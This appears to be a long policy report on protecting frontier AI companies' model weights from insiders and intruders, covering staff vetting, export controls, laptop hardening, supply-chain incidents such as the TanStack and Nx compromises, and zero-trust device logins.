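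The department announced the Texas raids in October, along with charges against two Americans. Greig reports that prosecutors accuse the pair of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states. That is roughly $43,000 per company, which suggests that many of the jobs were short. The total is less than half a percent of what the Treasury estimates the schemes earned in 2024 alone, although the alleged offences ran from 2019 to 2026.

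These workers seem to be mainly after salaries, but they also steal data, and some have threatened to leak it unless their employer paid them a large sum. Prosecutors listed healthcare, cybersecurity, retail and manufacturing among the industries affected. A frontier AI company has more worth stealing than most of these employers.

Employers can check for signs of the scheme at each step. The FBI (2025) advises companies to compare the photographs and contact details on identity documents with the applicant's online profiles, and to confirm jobs and degrees directly with past employers and universities. On a video call, the interviewer can ask the applicant to point the camera out of the window and answer questions about the area. Payroll staff can look for employees who share bank details or keep changing accounts. The FBI also recommends sending laptops only to the address on the employee's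 identity documents, unless they can prove they live elsewhere, and withholding all system access until the background check is complete.

Some of this advice is out of date. In July 2025 the FBI suggested asking applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, which could make AI-generated video malfunction, but such video has since improved. The FBI also recommended in-person drug tests or fingerprinting. By October 2026, however, it was warning that North Koreans pay Americans to take urine tests and give fingerprints for them, in which case a clean fingerprint check shows only that the American has no criminal record.

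The company therefore needs to check that it is dealing with the same person throughout. The face on the identity document should match the face at the interview, at the fingerprinting, on the first day and in meetings months later. The FBI suggests keeping images for this purpose, because the person who passes the interview is sometimes not the person who does the work. For roles with access to weights, a company can have new employees come to an office, show their original documents to someone who interviewed them, and work there regularly. That would defeat most versions of the remote scheme, but it would not stop a spy who applies under their own name and works in the office.

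Contractors are harder to check because another firm hires them. Some of the scheme's American helpers have set up front businesses that claim to supply short-term technical staff, so the supplier itself may be part of the fraud. A company can require its suppliers to follow the same procedure, but it is safer for the company to repeat the identity check for anyone who will log in to its systems. Thiergart and colleagues assign sensitivity levels to outside developers as well as employees. Contractors can gain access to a company's models, as data-labelling contractors did in April 2026 when they obtained a key to Anthropic's.

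### Checking history and conflicts of interest

An ordinary commercial background check covers criminal records and past employment, so it is good at finding undisclosed convictions and invented jobs. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues point out in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that it can't show whether somebody is vulnerable to blackmail over money, has worrying contacts with a foreign intelligence service, or might give in to coercion. A check also reveals nothing about a person who has never stolen before, and a state that plants an agent will presumably choose one with a clean record.

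Companies can cover part of this gap by asking applicants about conflicts of interest, including second jobs, shares in competitors, companies they own, and money from foreign governments. US arms export rules offer a model for questions about foreign ties. In certain cases, they have employers screen for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

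Screening questions help even though most of the answers come from the applicant, who can lie, because a lie discovered later is a clear breach. If an employee signed a statement that they had no outside business but turns out to run one, the company can remove their access without proving theft. Honest employees also learn from the questions what they should report. Gekker and colleagues suggest that conventional checks may not be enough, citing the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

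### Interviewing and deciding

Interviews with the applicant and with referees can reveal things that are not in any database. For example, a former manager may mention a dispute over missing files that never reached a court. Interviewers can also ask about gaps or contradictions in the disclosure form. They are much less reliable at judging character. People can hide an unpleasant personality for an hour, and nobody knows very precisely which traits predict theft, because companies rarely report their insider cases.

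Any check will flag some honest people. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 intends harm, and that the whole screening process flags 80% of those people and 2% of everybody else. Among 10,000 applicants, it would flag 8 of the 10 who intend harm and about 200 others. Only about 4% of flagged applicants would intend harm. Among those who passed, about one in 5,000 would intend harm, down from one in 1,000 among all applicants.

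So screening of this quality would be well worth having, but a company that rejected everyone it flagged would turn away about 25 honest people for each dangerous one. A flag should lead to more questions, since the applicant may have a good explanation for an odd payment or a gap in their employment. If doubts remain, the company can often offer a role with less access. For the most sensitive roles, Just Security suggests that companies adapt the government's guidelines for deciding on clearances, which weigh factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. It also helps if someone other than the hiring manager makes the decision, since the manager wants to fill the post.

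Vetting takes time, and teams will push for new colleagues to start before it is finished. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access if other controls make up for the missing checks. For instance, a new researcher could work on public models for the first few weeks.

### Rescreening

Many insiders were honest when they joined. They may have later run into debt, fallen out with the company, or come under pressure from a foreign government. The SL5 Standard has companies screen people again every 18 months at SenL-1 and more often at each higher level, reaching every 13 months at SenL-5. It also has them rescreen anyone who moves to a more sensitive role or whose behaviour raises an alert.

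If someone's circumstances change at a random moment, the next screening is on average nine months away at the lowest level, where the interval is 18 months, and six and a half months away at the highest, where it is 13. The difference is only two and a half months, and a thief needs far less time than either wait. RAND's six-monthly screening at SL3 is more frequent, though the check may be lighter. Between screenings, the company depends on monitoring. In the SL5 draft, this ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lower levels to close observation of how custodians use the most restricted systems.

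### What government help could add

Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited. They regard their five levels as the strongest feasible private imitation of a government clearance. The alternative is to partner with the government through classified contracts, an information-sharing arrangement, or new legal powers.

Government investigators can look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may use a polygraph. Lying to them can be a crime. They can also check intelligence files that companies can't see, which is the only practical way to learn that a former colleague on friendly terms with the applicant works for a foreign intelligence service.

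Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to bring some of this to AI companies. The government could extend its clearance process to researchers in sensitive roles. Or it could run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. Their other proposals include:

- legislation that sets security requirements, including protection against insiders, for AI companies with defence contracts
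- unclassified briefings from the government's AI Security Center on how states target AI staff
- help for companies to obtain facility clearances, which allow a site to handle classified work
- legal authority for companies to use some elements of government vetting themselves

More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society helped choose and rank the priorities in that paper. Enhanced background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and were not in the top ten for importance. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly restrictive vetting can slow research, deter talented applicants, and leave the company dependent on a few cleared people.

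National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from early June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. Just Security suggests that the government could withhold sensitive intelligence and send companies only a recommendation about a person's access. This would protect the government's sources, but the company would have to act on advice whose reasons it couldn't examine, and the employee would find it hard to contest a mistake.

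### Privacy and discrimination law

Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies to background reports that employers obtain from outside firms. The employer must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the applicant request a copy of the report.

These rules let applicants correct errors, which matters when most flagged people are innocent. They also make it hard to investigate a suspected spy without alerting them. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because nobody should share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. Just Security proposes that Congress override the procedural parts of such laws only for a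 defined set of sensitive AI roles. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring under California and Illinois privacy laws as an unsolved problem.

Federal law also prevents companies from fully replicating the screening for a government security clearance. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using lie detectors, and the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts questions about physical and mental health.

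Discrimination law limits how a company may treat foreign applicants. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars employers from favoring citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A manager who rejects everyone with a Chinese surname is breaking the law, and will also turn away American citizens. Asking all candidates for a role the same questions about travel, outside income and foreign contacts is much easier to defend.

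### Export rules and technology control plans

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The rules don't treat permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons, so this mainly affects staff on temporary visas and those in offices abroad.

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under this rule for decades. They comply with it by using a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for commitment from management, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan lets most employees work normally and isolates the few tasks that need a licence.

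At AI companies, a model can also produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. An employee who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of weapons might receive an answer that legally counts as controlled technical data. Just Security therefore recommends that AI companies log the prompts staff give internal models and the models' outputs, whereas other industries log who opened which document.

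Some people will still need a licence. Each application covers one person, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision. Existing exceptions cover nationals of some partner countries but not of China. The government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals for technology under the separate arms-export rules. A company can't always tell in advance which rules a model's answer will fall under, so Just Security accepts that the company may have to exclude some employees from tests designed to draw out information about weapons.

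### The letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the government briefly applied export controls to whole models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees, some of whom presumably worked on those models.

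The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, and Anthropic began restoring access. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* reports that the shutdown lasted nineteen days. The settlement covered only those two models, so the government could impose similar controls on another model or company.

A company can prepare for this by identifying in advance which employees count as foreign persons under the export rules and by building a way to switch off a model for a defined group. It can then comply within hours without stopping everyone's work. It should also make sure that no essential task, such as responding to a security incident, depends entirely on people who could lose access overnight because of a letter.

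### The dispute over foreign staff

The letter revived an earlier debate. Administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models altogether, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security recounts. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that June.

The case for exclusion is based on the limits of vetting. Screening looks for warning signs in a person's past conduct and existing contacts, but a government can put pressure on someone who shows none. It can threaten the parents of a researcher who may have been loyal until then. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. American companies often can't verify records in an applicant's home country, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out an equivalent screening process for non-citizens.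 A company also can't reverse the theft of model weights if it misjudges someone.

Supporters of exclusion can add that the US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens. If a frontier model is as important to national security as the secrets those clearances protect, it seems odd to guard it less strictly. A rule based on nationality is also simple to apply, and doesn't depend on the judgement of a company that is short of researchers and eager to hire.

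One argument for vetting individuals rather than excluding whole groups is that exclusion might remove many researchers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent, found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. Just Security, which reports both groups' findings, notes that individual companies don't publish their own figures.

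These numbers overstate the direct effect of a ban, because many foreign-born researchers have become citizens or permanent residents, and some foreign-educated ones were born American. The loss could still be large, and it would help rivals. China actively recruits AI researchers. A ban could therefore cause some of the worst leaks, because a researcher shut out of an American company can take a job in Beijing and bring everything they remember about training methods.

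Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The people who host laptops for North Korea are often Americans, and at least one was a serving soldier. A foreign intelligence service that could no longer place its own nationals would put more effort into recruiting citizens with debts or grievances, whom a nationality rule would not screen out. Under some arms-export rules, access already depends on a person's contacts and conduct, and nationality alone doesn't rule it out.

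The case for excluding foreign staff depends largely on what "access" means. The June letter covered anyone who used the models, but a person who can only send prompts to a server can't steal the weights. Barring foreign staff from that kind of use would greatly reduce the research a company could do, and would protect mainly against misuse of the model's answers, which the company can log and limit. The case for exclusion is much stronger for the few people who can copy the weights. Misjudging one of them could lead to the theft of the model, and a company could fill their posts from a smaller pool without losing many researchers.

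Even for those posts, a citizenship rule would supplement vetting. Citizens would still need to pass an investigation and get a second person's approval to move the files. How much the rule adds to these checks depends on how often foreign governments manage to coerce people who have passed a thorough investigation. Intelligence agencies may have some idea, but the public evidence doesn't settle it.

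## Buying, issuing and configuring work laptops

An AI researcher's work laptop holds logins to the systems that store model weights, even if the laptop has no weights on it. It may also hold training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers keep code on their own hard drives.

Some AI companies appear to have been lax about laptops in the past. The Washington Times (2024) reported on an inquiry into security at leading AI developers by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. Gladstone had learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision, and its chief executive described staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. Gladstone didn't say which companies had which problems, so it is unclear how common these habits were, and the account is more than two years old. In May 2025 Anthropic, one of the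 companies whose staff Gladstone had met, listed vetted hardware vendors, managed laptop configurations and application allowlisting among its security measures.

### Buying and receiving the laptop

A laptop can be unsafe before its user first opens it. Someone with access to it at the warehouse, the reseller or the courier could swap a component or install altered firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. Security software may not detect either change, because it relies on the hardware and firmware beneath it.

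The company buys only a few laptop models, either from the maker or from a reseller it has checked, and doesn't let staff buy their own on expenses. Having few models makes tampering easier to spot, because technicians learn what an untouched machine looks like inside.

Companies should order laptops for general stock, without attaching researchers' names to the orders. Suppose a company orders 500 laptops, hands them out at random, and has 20 employees with access to the model weights. An attacker who tampers with one laptop in the shipment has a 4% chance of it going to one of those 20 people. If the order had listed who would get each laptop, the attacker could have picked the one for the head of model training. With an anonymous shipment, the attacker would have to tamper with about 17 laptops for an even chance that at least one went to someone with access. A technician who opened ten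 of the 500 at random would then have almost a 30% chance of opening at least one of the 17.

The laptops arrive at a company office in boxes with numbered seals. A technician checks the seals, compares the serial numbers with a list the manufacturer sent separately, and opens a sample of the laptops to compare their insides with photographs of a clean machine. The technician also reinstalls the firmware and operating system from the manufacturer's copies. A skilled attacker can replace a seal, so an intact seal is only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the laptop.

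The company then records each laptop's serial number, order, location, current holder and repairs in an asset register, which the login system can later use to recognise the company's devices. The company hands the laptop over in person where it can, which makes it harder for North Korean laptop farms to obtain one.

How much of this is worth doing depends on the attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce supply-chain assurance at ISL3, and RAND's benchmarks for weights include frequent inspection for tampering only at SL5. None of the compromises described below involved altered hardware. A company with limited time should buy from reputable sources, maintain the register, and spend most of its effort on configuration.

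### Enrolling and configuring it

The company registers each laptop's serial number with the manufacturer. When the laptop first goes online, the manufacturer's servers direct it to the company's mobile device management (MDM) system, which installs the company's settings. The same thing happens if somebody erases the laptop and sets it up again. Through MDM, administrators can change settings, install updates, see which laptops are out of date, and lock or erase a laptop remotely.

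With **verified boot**, each stage of startup checks the digital signature of the next before running it, beginning with code fixed in the chip. This stops someone who gets ten minutes with the laptop in a hotel room from installing an altered operating system that records passwords. It does not stop a malicious program that the user starts after logging in.

**Disk encryption** makes the drive unreadable without a key, even if a thief removes it from the laptop. The laptop's security chip releases the key when the user logs in. After that, every program the user runs can read their files, so the company also sets the screen to lock after a few minutes of inactivity. The company keeps recovery keys for employees who forget their passwords, and has to guard those keys closely.

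**Installing security updates promptly** fixes known flaws, like the one that let attackers into the LastPass employee's computer. But a faulty update can disable a whole company's computers, so administrators usually release updates in stages. Markowsky and White describe in *Santa Past, Present, And Future* how Google rolled out new versions of Santa, its security tool for Macs, to 1% of machines, then 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of them. An urgent fix has to move through these stages within hours.

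**Removing standing administrator rights** protects the other settings. An administrator can switch off encryption or security software, and so can any malicious program an administrator starts. Employees therefore use ordinary accounts and ask for administrator rights when a task requires them, perhaps for half an hour at a time. Even without those rights, a malicious program can still read everything the employee can read, including many saved credentials.

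**Browser-extension control** allows the browser to load only extensions (add-on programs) that the company has approved. Many extensions can read every page the user opens, including internal documents, and they update automatically. An extension that was harmless when the employee installed it can become dangerous if its developer sells it or loses control of their account.

**Blocking USB storage** prevents people from copying files to a drive and keeps infected files on a drive from reaching the laptop. North Pole Security, which sells a commercial platform built on Santa, lets customers block removable storage, make it read-only, or prevent programs on it from running. A read-only rule suits people who receive data on drives but never need to send any. These rules cover only storage, so they may not stop a malicious device that identifies itself as a keyboard. Closing the ports to all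 unapproved devices, as RAND calls for at SL3, blocks both unapproved drives and fake keyboards.

**Blocks on personal cloud accounts** are trickier because employees may use the same service at work and at home, so blocking it entirely would stop legitimate work. Instead, the company can configure the browser or network to accept only logins to its own accounts, and prevent personal file-syncing programs from running. In an example from Markowsky and White, one rule allows all software from a developer and a narrower rule blocks that developer's cloud-storage program.

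### Protecting the management system

MDM gives a few administrators power over every laptop, so an attacker who takes over an administrator's account has the same power. On 11 March 2026 a cyberattack disrupted the medical technology company Stryker worldwide. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that the attackers probably got into Stryker's console for Intune, Microsoft's management system. They then reportedly used Intune's own remote-wipe feature to reset the company's devices, which required no malicious software. The article also reports that Check Point Research identified the attackers as the Iran-linked group Handala.

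The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with advice for all organisations that use such systems. CISA (2026) recommends giving each administrator the fewest permissions that the job requires, including limits on which devices they can affect. It also recommends using login methods that resist phishing and requiring a second administrator to approve wiping devices, running scripts or changing configurations.

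For an AI company, the console's ability to install software is a greater risk than its ability to erase laptops. Someone who could run a program on every researcher's laptop at once could defeat dual authorisation. Having a separate group of administrators for the laptops of people with access to weights would limit this risk, because one stolen account could no longer reach every laptop.

### Application allowlisting for people who write code

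Letting a laptop run only approved programs works well for an accountant who uses the same dozen all year, but it is harder to apply to a researcher, who may create dozens of new programs in a day. Each time a researcher compiles code, or translates it into a form the computer can run, this produces a new file.

When a program tries to start, the open-source tool Santa checks it against a set of rules. The narrowest kind of rule identifies one exact version of a program by its cryptographic fingerprint, so an ordinary update requires a new rule. A broader kind covers every version of one product, and the broadest covers everything a given developer has signed. Broad rules save work, but anyone who steals the developer's signing key can sign programs that those rules will allow.

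The company also has to choose what happens to a program that no rule covers.

| Mode | What happens to an unknown program | Protection | Cost to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It runs, and the tool records it | None at the time, though the record helps investigators | Almost none |
| Block | It doesn't run until an administrator adds a rule | Strongest | A wait for every new tool |
| Approve on request | It doesn't run until the user asks and the request passes a check | Depends on the quality of the check | Usually minutes |

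North Pole Security's *Execution rules* recommends starting in monitor mode, building the list from what people run, and then switching to blocking one department at a time. Staying in monitor mode would leave malware free to run. North Pole Security's *Approval workflows* warns that strict blocking makes the IT department a bottleneck and pushes frustrated staff towards unapproved tools. In the company's self-service version of approve-on-request, users can approve a program themselves if it passes automated checks against malware databases. These checks are good at recognising known malware, but a new program written for a single target may well pass them, so people with access to weights should need a human approver.

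Google has used allowlisting on a large scale. Markowsky and White, who led work on Santa there, report that most devices blocked unknown programs by default. Maintaining the lists centrally was "not feasible at scale", so Google used "social voting", in which employees vote for programs they trust. North Pole Security says this approach protected more than 100,000 Macs. Both accounts come from people who now sell the technology, and neither measures how many attacks it stopped, but they are still good evidence that a company with many programmers can work while blocking unknown programs.

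Anthropic introduced allowlisting as part of its ASL-3 measures, but it hasn't published what share of its laptops is covered or how strict the rules are. It claims only that allowlisting and EDR software together block "less sophisticated malware". The company also planned to allow fewer exceptions to its controls. Exceptions matter because the people most likely to need one, such as engineers who work on training systems, often have the most valuable access.

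#### Compiled programs and scripts

Santa handles compiled code through "transitive allowlisting". An administrator marks a compiler as trusted, and Santa then automatically approves any program that compiler produces, with each approval lasting six months. A researcher can compile and run code without asking for approval, while a program downloaded from a website still won't start. However, a trusted compiler will also turn malicious source code into an approved program. When approval gets in the way of urgent work, an administrator can put one laptop into monitor mode for a limited time.

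Scripts are a bigger gap for AI companies, because much AI research uses Python. A Python script normally runs inside another program, the Python interpreter, which the company has already approved. An allowlist that checks programs as they start therefore sees only the interpreter. It will stop a fake meeting app but may let through a poisoned Python package. (AI coding agents widen the gap, since they can install packages and run scripts on an employee's behalf.)

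File-access rules close part of this gap by limiting which programs can open a particular file. In Markowsky and White's example, only Chrome and the Mac's search indexer can read the file where Chrome stores its cookies, which include session tokens. A malicious script could still run, but it couldn't copy the tokens from that file.

### The TanStack and Nx compromises

In May 2026, one set of poisoned packages led to compromises at several technology companies. In *Postmortem*, Hsu (2026) reconstructs how the attack spread through the computer of one developer who contributed to Nx, a set of programming tools. All times are in UTC.

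1. Shortly after 19:20 on 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular collection of open-source software. The attacker used TanStack's own publishing system, so the packages carried valid proof of origin.
2. At 20:43 the Nx contributor installed the components for an outside project. One of them was a malicious TanStack package, then 77 minutes old. The project had a setting that rejected packages less than seven days old, but it also specified an older version of pnpm, the program that installs packages. That version didn't support the setting and ignored it without a warning.
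3. The package ran a script that collected credentials, including the contributor's access token for GitHub. The malware was using the token within 74 seconds.
4. Over the following days the attacker used the token in Nx's code repositories and deleted records of automated jobs. The evidence was in the audit log, but nobody was monitoring it.
5. At 12:30 on 18 May the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Nx didn't require a second person to approve releases of this product.
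6. A maintainer who wasn't expecting a release saw a routine notification email and removed the extension from Microsoft's marketplace about 17 minutes after the upload. It stayed on a second marketplace, which sends no such emails, until 13:09.
7. In the meantime, it had reached a GitHub employee's device, and the attacker copied GitHub's internal code.

GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) attributes the breach to a poisoned third-party extension and calls the attacker's claim of about 3,800 stolen repositories "directionally consistent" with its findings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) identifies the extension as the malicious version of Nx Console. Microsoft counted only 28 installations from its marketplace, but Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. Neither company had reconciled the two figures when Hsu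 wrote. Automatic updates probably explain how a version available so briefly could reach so many machines.

The TanStack attack also affected AI companies, including OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026). OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited set of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its intellectual property or user data. But the repositories contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them and told Mac users to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June.

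A waiting period would have stopped the malicious TanStack package at both companies. Checking where the package came from would not have helped, because its proof of origin was genuine. A public warning about the packages appeared less than five hours after their release, so even a one-day wait would have been enough. However, a waiting period also delays security fixes unless somebody can approve them early, and it works only if other people install new packages sooner and discover the problem.

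Both organisations had already chosen the right protection. OpenAI was still rolling out its new package settings after an earlier incident, and the two devices hadn't received them. Nx staff were supposed to run GitHub's command-line tool through a password manager, which would have kept the token off the disk, but the company couldn't check whether they did. A policy that reaches 95% of 2,000 laptops leaves 100 exposed, and an attacker who poisons a popular package needs only one of them. Administrators therefore need to check that a setting works on each laptop, as well as that it was sent. To test a setting that blocks new packages for a waiting period, they could have each laptop try to install a harmless package published that morning and confirm that the attempt fails.

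Most of the other laptop settings would have done little to stop the malware, because it ran with the contributor's permissions, on an unlocked computer, through tools that a programmer needs. Even a file-access rule might have failed, since a malicious program could get the token from GitHub's tool instead of reading the file. Nx now forbids its developers from using the tool directly. Companies can also manage code-editor extensions as they manage browser extensions, with an approved list and a delay before updates.

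### Moving the work off the laptop

A company can also keep code and credentials off the laptop by giving the researcher a remote workstation. The researcher's files and programs stay on a computer in a data centre, and the laptop displays that computer's screen and sends back keystrokes. A thin client is a stripped-down device that does little else.

| | Work on the laptop | Remote workstation used from a laptop | Remote workstation used from a thin client |
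|---|---|---|---|
| If somebody steals the device | They get an encrypted copy of the work | They get little research data, but perhaps saved logins | They get almost nothing |
| If the researcher installs a poisoned package | It runs alongside their email and browser sessions | It runs on the workstation | It runs on the workstation |
| If an attacker controls the device | They can copy files and credentials | They can watch the screen and type as the researcher | The same, but the device is harder to take over |
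| Without a network connection | Work continues | Work stops | Work stops |

A poisoned package can still steal any credentials on the workstation after the work moves there, and the workstation may have a faster connection to the training cluster than any laptop. But the company has much more control over a machine in its own data centre. It can rebuild the workstation from a clean copy every night, allow it to contact only a few approved addresses, and give each project a separate one. The company also needs to turn off shared clipboards and file transfer, or the data will end up back on the laptop.

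Working on a remote machine feels less responsive, because each keystroke has to travel to the data centre and back. A delay of a tenth of a second makes typing annoying, so researchers far from the data centre will dislike it most. Some companies may prefer to run the editor on the laptop and the code remotely. This feels faster, but an extension like the malicious Nx Console could still search the laptop for credentials.

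AI researchers give up less by using remote workstations than most programmers would, because frontier models are far too large to train on a laptop and much of their work already runs in a data centre. It makes sense to require remote workstations for people who handle weights or closely held training methods, and to let others work locally on well-managed laptops. This also fits Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' aim of reducing the number of devices that hold sensitive insights.

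### Personal devices and phones

A company can issue every device that staff use for work, or it can let them use their own with a managed work area, which is a separate, encrypted part of the device for work apps and data. The company can stop people from copying data out of this area and can erase it without deleting their personal files. Employees carry one phone instead of two, and the company buys fewer devices. However, the company doesn't control the device's operating system. An attacker who takes over the whole device may be able to read the screen and record what the user types, even in the work area.

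The LastPass breach of 2022 shows how a personal computer can undo protections at work. According to the ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd penalty notice*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the attacker began with a developer's company-issued MacBook Pro and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. Investigators never established how the attacker got into the laptop, partly because the attacker hid their tracks and partly because a scheduled operating system upgrade happened at the same time. (Sending logs to a central server would preserve more of this kind of evidence.)

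The attacker still needed a key to decrypt the backups of customer data. Four senior employees kept it in their work password vaults, and the attacker recorded one of these employees' keystrokes on a personal computer. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* adds that the attacker got past multifactor authentication with a cookie that marked the device as trusted. LastPass let employees link their personal and work vaults, so the same password opened both.

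LastPass had replaced its credentials after the first intrusion. A security specialist quoted by Assured (2026) calls this futile, because the attacker already had access to the vault where the new credentials would be stored. LastPass banned staff from linking the vaults in May 2023. The ICO's *Password manager provider fined* (2025) reports no evidence that the attacker decrypted customers' passwords.

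Issuing a company laptop wouldn't have prevented this on its own, because the work vault could also be opened from a personal device. The company would also have had to block logins from devices it hadn't issued. The company also needs to stop browsers from syncing saved passwords to personal accounts, which can copy work credentials to a home computer without the employee noticing.

Using personal devices for work also creates risks for employees. Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* relays reports from staff in Ireland that anyone with Microsoft Outlook on a personal phone had their device wiped. Stryker told employees to remove its management software and work apps from their own devices. A company that allows personal phones should therefore limit its remote-wipe permission to the work area, so that an attacker who takes over the company's management console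 can't use it to erase the rest of the phone.

The case for company-only laptops is strong because the company needs to control everything from startup to browser extensions, and a laptop costs little next to an AI researcher's salary. Most employees can safely read email and check their calendar in a work area on their own phone, but administrators and people with access to weights should have company phones. They should also log in with physical security keys so that their access doesn't depend on a phone.

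### Repair, loss and disposal

A laptop sent out for repair leaves the company's custody, so technicians should erase it first and send it only to the maker or an approved repairer. They should also give the employee a spare. When the laptop returns, they should inspect and enrol it again as if it were new. If a fault prevents them from erasing the drive, the company can keep or destroy it and pay for a replacement.

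When an employee loses a laptop, the company should first end its login sessions and replace any credentials stored on it, because these steps work immediately. A command to lock or erase the laptop takes effect only when the device next goes online, and a careful thief will keep it offline. While the laptop is offline, disk encryption protects the data. The company should never punish an honest report of a loss, because an employee who fears trouble may spend a day searching before telling anyone. If the laptop turns up, technicians inspect it before anyone uses it again, as they do with laptops that return from risky travel.

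When a laptop is retired, technicians can erase its encrypted drive in seconds by destroying the encryption key, which makes the data unreadable. They can also shred the drive if the laptop held especially sensitive work. Anthropic's physical security measures include procedures for securely destroying storage media. After erasing or shredding the drive, technicians record the disposal in the asset register, revoke the device's access, and release its serial number from the management system. If they forget to revoke access, the company's systems may continue to accept the laptop after it has a new owner.

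## Letting only authorised devices connect

Once a company has registered and configured its laptops, it can refuse logins from every other machine. A login from an unknown computer should fail even if the password is correct and the person typing it is a senior researcher.

Attackers collect passwords through phishing, malware and old breaches, so a correct password doesn't prove that an employee is logging in. If a login also requires a company laptop, an attacker in another country who has the password must also get hold of a company laptop or take control of one. The requirement also protects honest employees by keeping them off unknown computers, which lack the company's security settings and may already contain malware, as the LastPass employee's home computer did.

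One-time codes don't stop attackers who steal session cookies. Abdullahi (2026), in *BigBear 2.0 Bypasses Microsoft 365 MFA at 258 Firms*, reports on a phishing service that got past multifactor authentication this way. In the usual version of this attack, the victim types a password and a code into a fake login page, which passes both to the real site and keeps the cookie that the real site returns.

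### BeyondCorp and zero trust

Companies used to decide access by location. A computer on the office network, or connected to it from outside through a virtual private network (VPN), could reach internal systems, and other computers couldn't. An intruder who took over one machine on the network could therefore reach many of those systems.

Google replaced this arrangement with a design it named BeyondCorp, which puts internal applications behind a proxy that anyone on the internet can contact but that lets through only recognised users on managed devices (Ward and Beyer, *BeyondCorp*, 2014). An engineer in a coffee shop goes through the same checks as one in the office. Even in the office, a laptop has to identify itself to join the staff network, and an unrecognised machine is put on a guest network or one with very limited access.

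This approach is now known as zero trust, because no one is trusted just for being on a particular network. Vendors often use "conditional access" for the rules that decide who gets in and from which devices. The current reference from NIST, the US standards agency, is *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, June 2025), for which NIST and 24 technology companies built 19 example systems. Their general design has a policy engine that makes each access decision, a policy administrator that carries it out, and an enforcement point that all traffic to a protected system must pass through. The examples ran in a laboratory, so they show that companies can build such systems from commercial products, but not how many real attacks the systems would stop.

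### One login, step by step

Suppose a researcher opens her laptop to work on a repository of training code.

1. The laptop proves which machine it is. When the company enrolled it, the laptop's security chip created a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key. The company then issued a **device certificate**, a signed digital document that links the public key to the laptop's entry in the asset register. At login, the server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature. The number is different each time, so a recording of an old login is useless.
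2. The laptop provides an **attestation** of the software it started with. During startup, the chip receives a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs. It combines each fingerprint with the previous result: new value = hash(old value, fingerprint). Software can add to this chain but can't set it to a value of its choice, so an altered operating system leaves a different final value. The chip signs the final value along with another random number, and the server compares it with the values for approved software.
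3. The company's systems run a **health check**, which compares the laptop's current state with the company's rules. For example, the disk must be encrypted, updates must be installed and EDR software must be running. Most of this information comes from management software on the laptop.
4. The researcher touches her hardware security key, a small device that plugs into the laptop. This is **phishing-resistant authentication**, meaning that the response works only on the genuine site. The browser gives the key the address of the site, and the key signs a response tied to that address. A fake login page has a different address, so it can't obtain a response that the real site would accept.
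5. The policy engine weighs the results. In Ward and Beyer's example, a tool for reviewing code, it confirms that the user is an engineer, that the device is managed and in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level. If any check fails, it denies the request.
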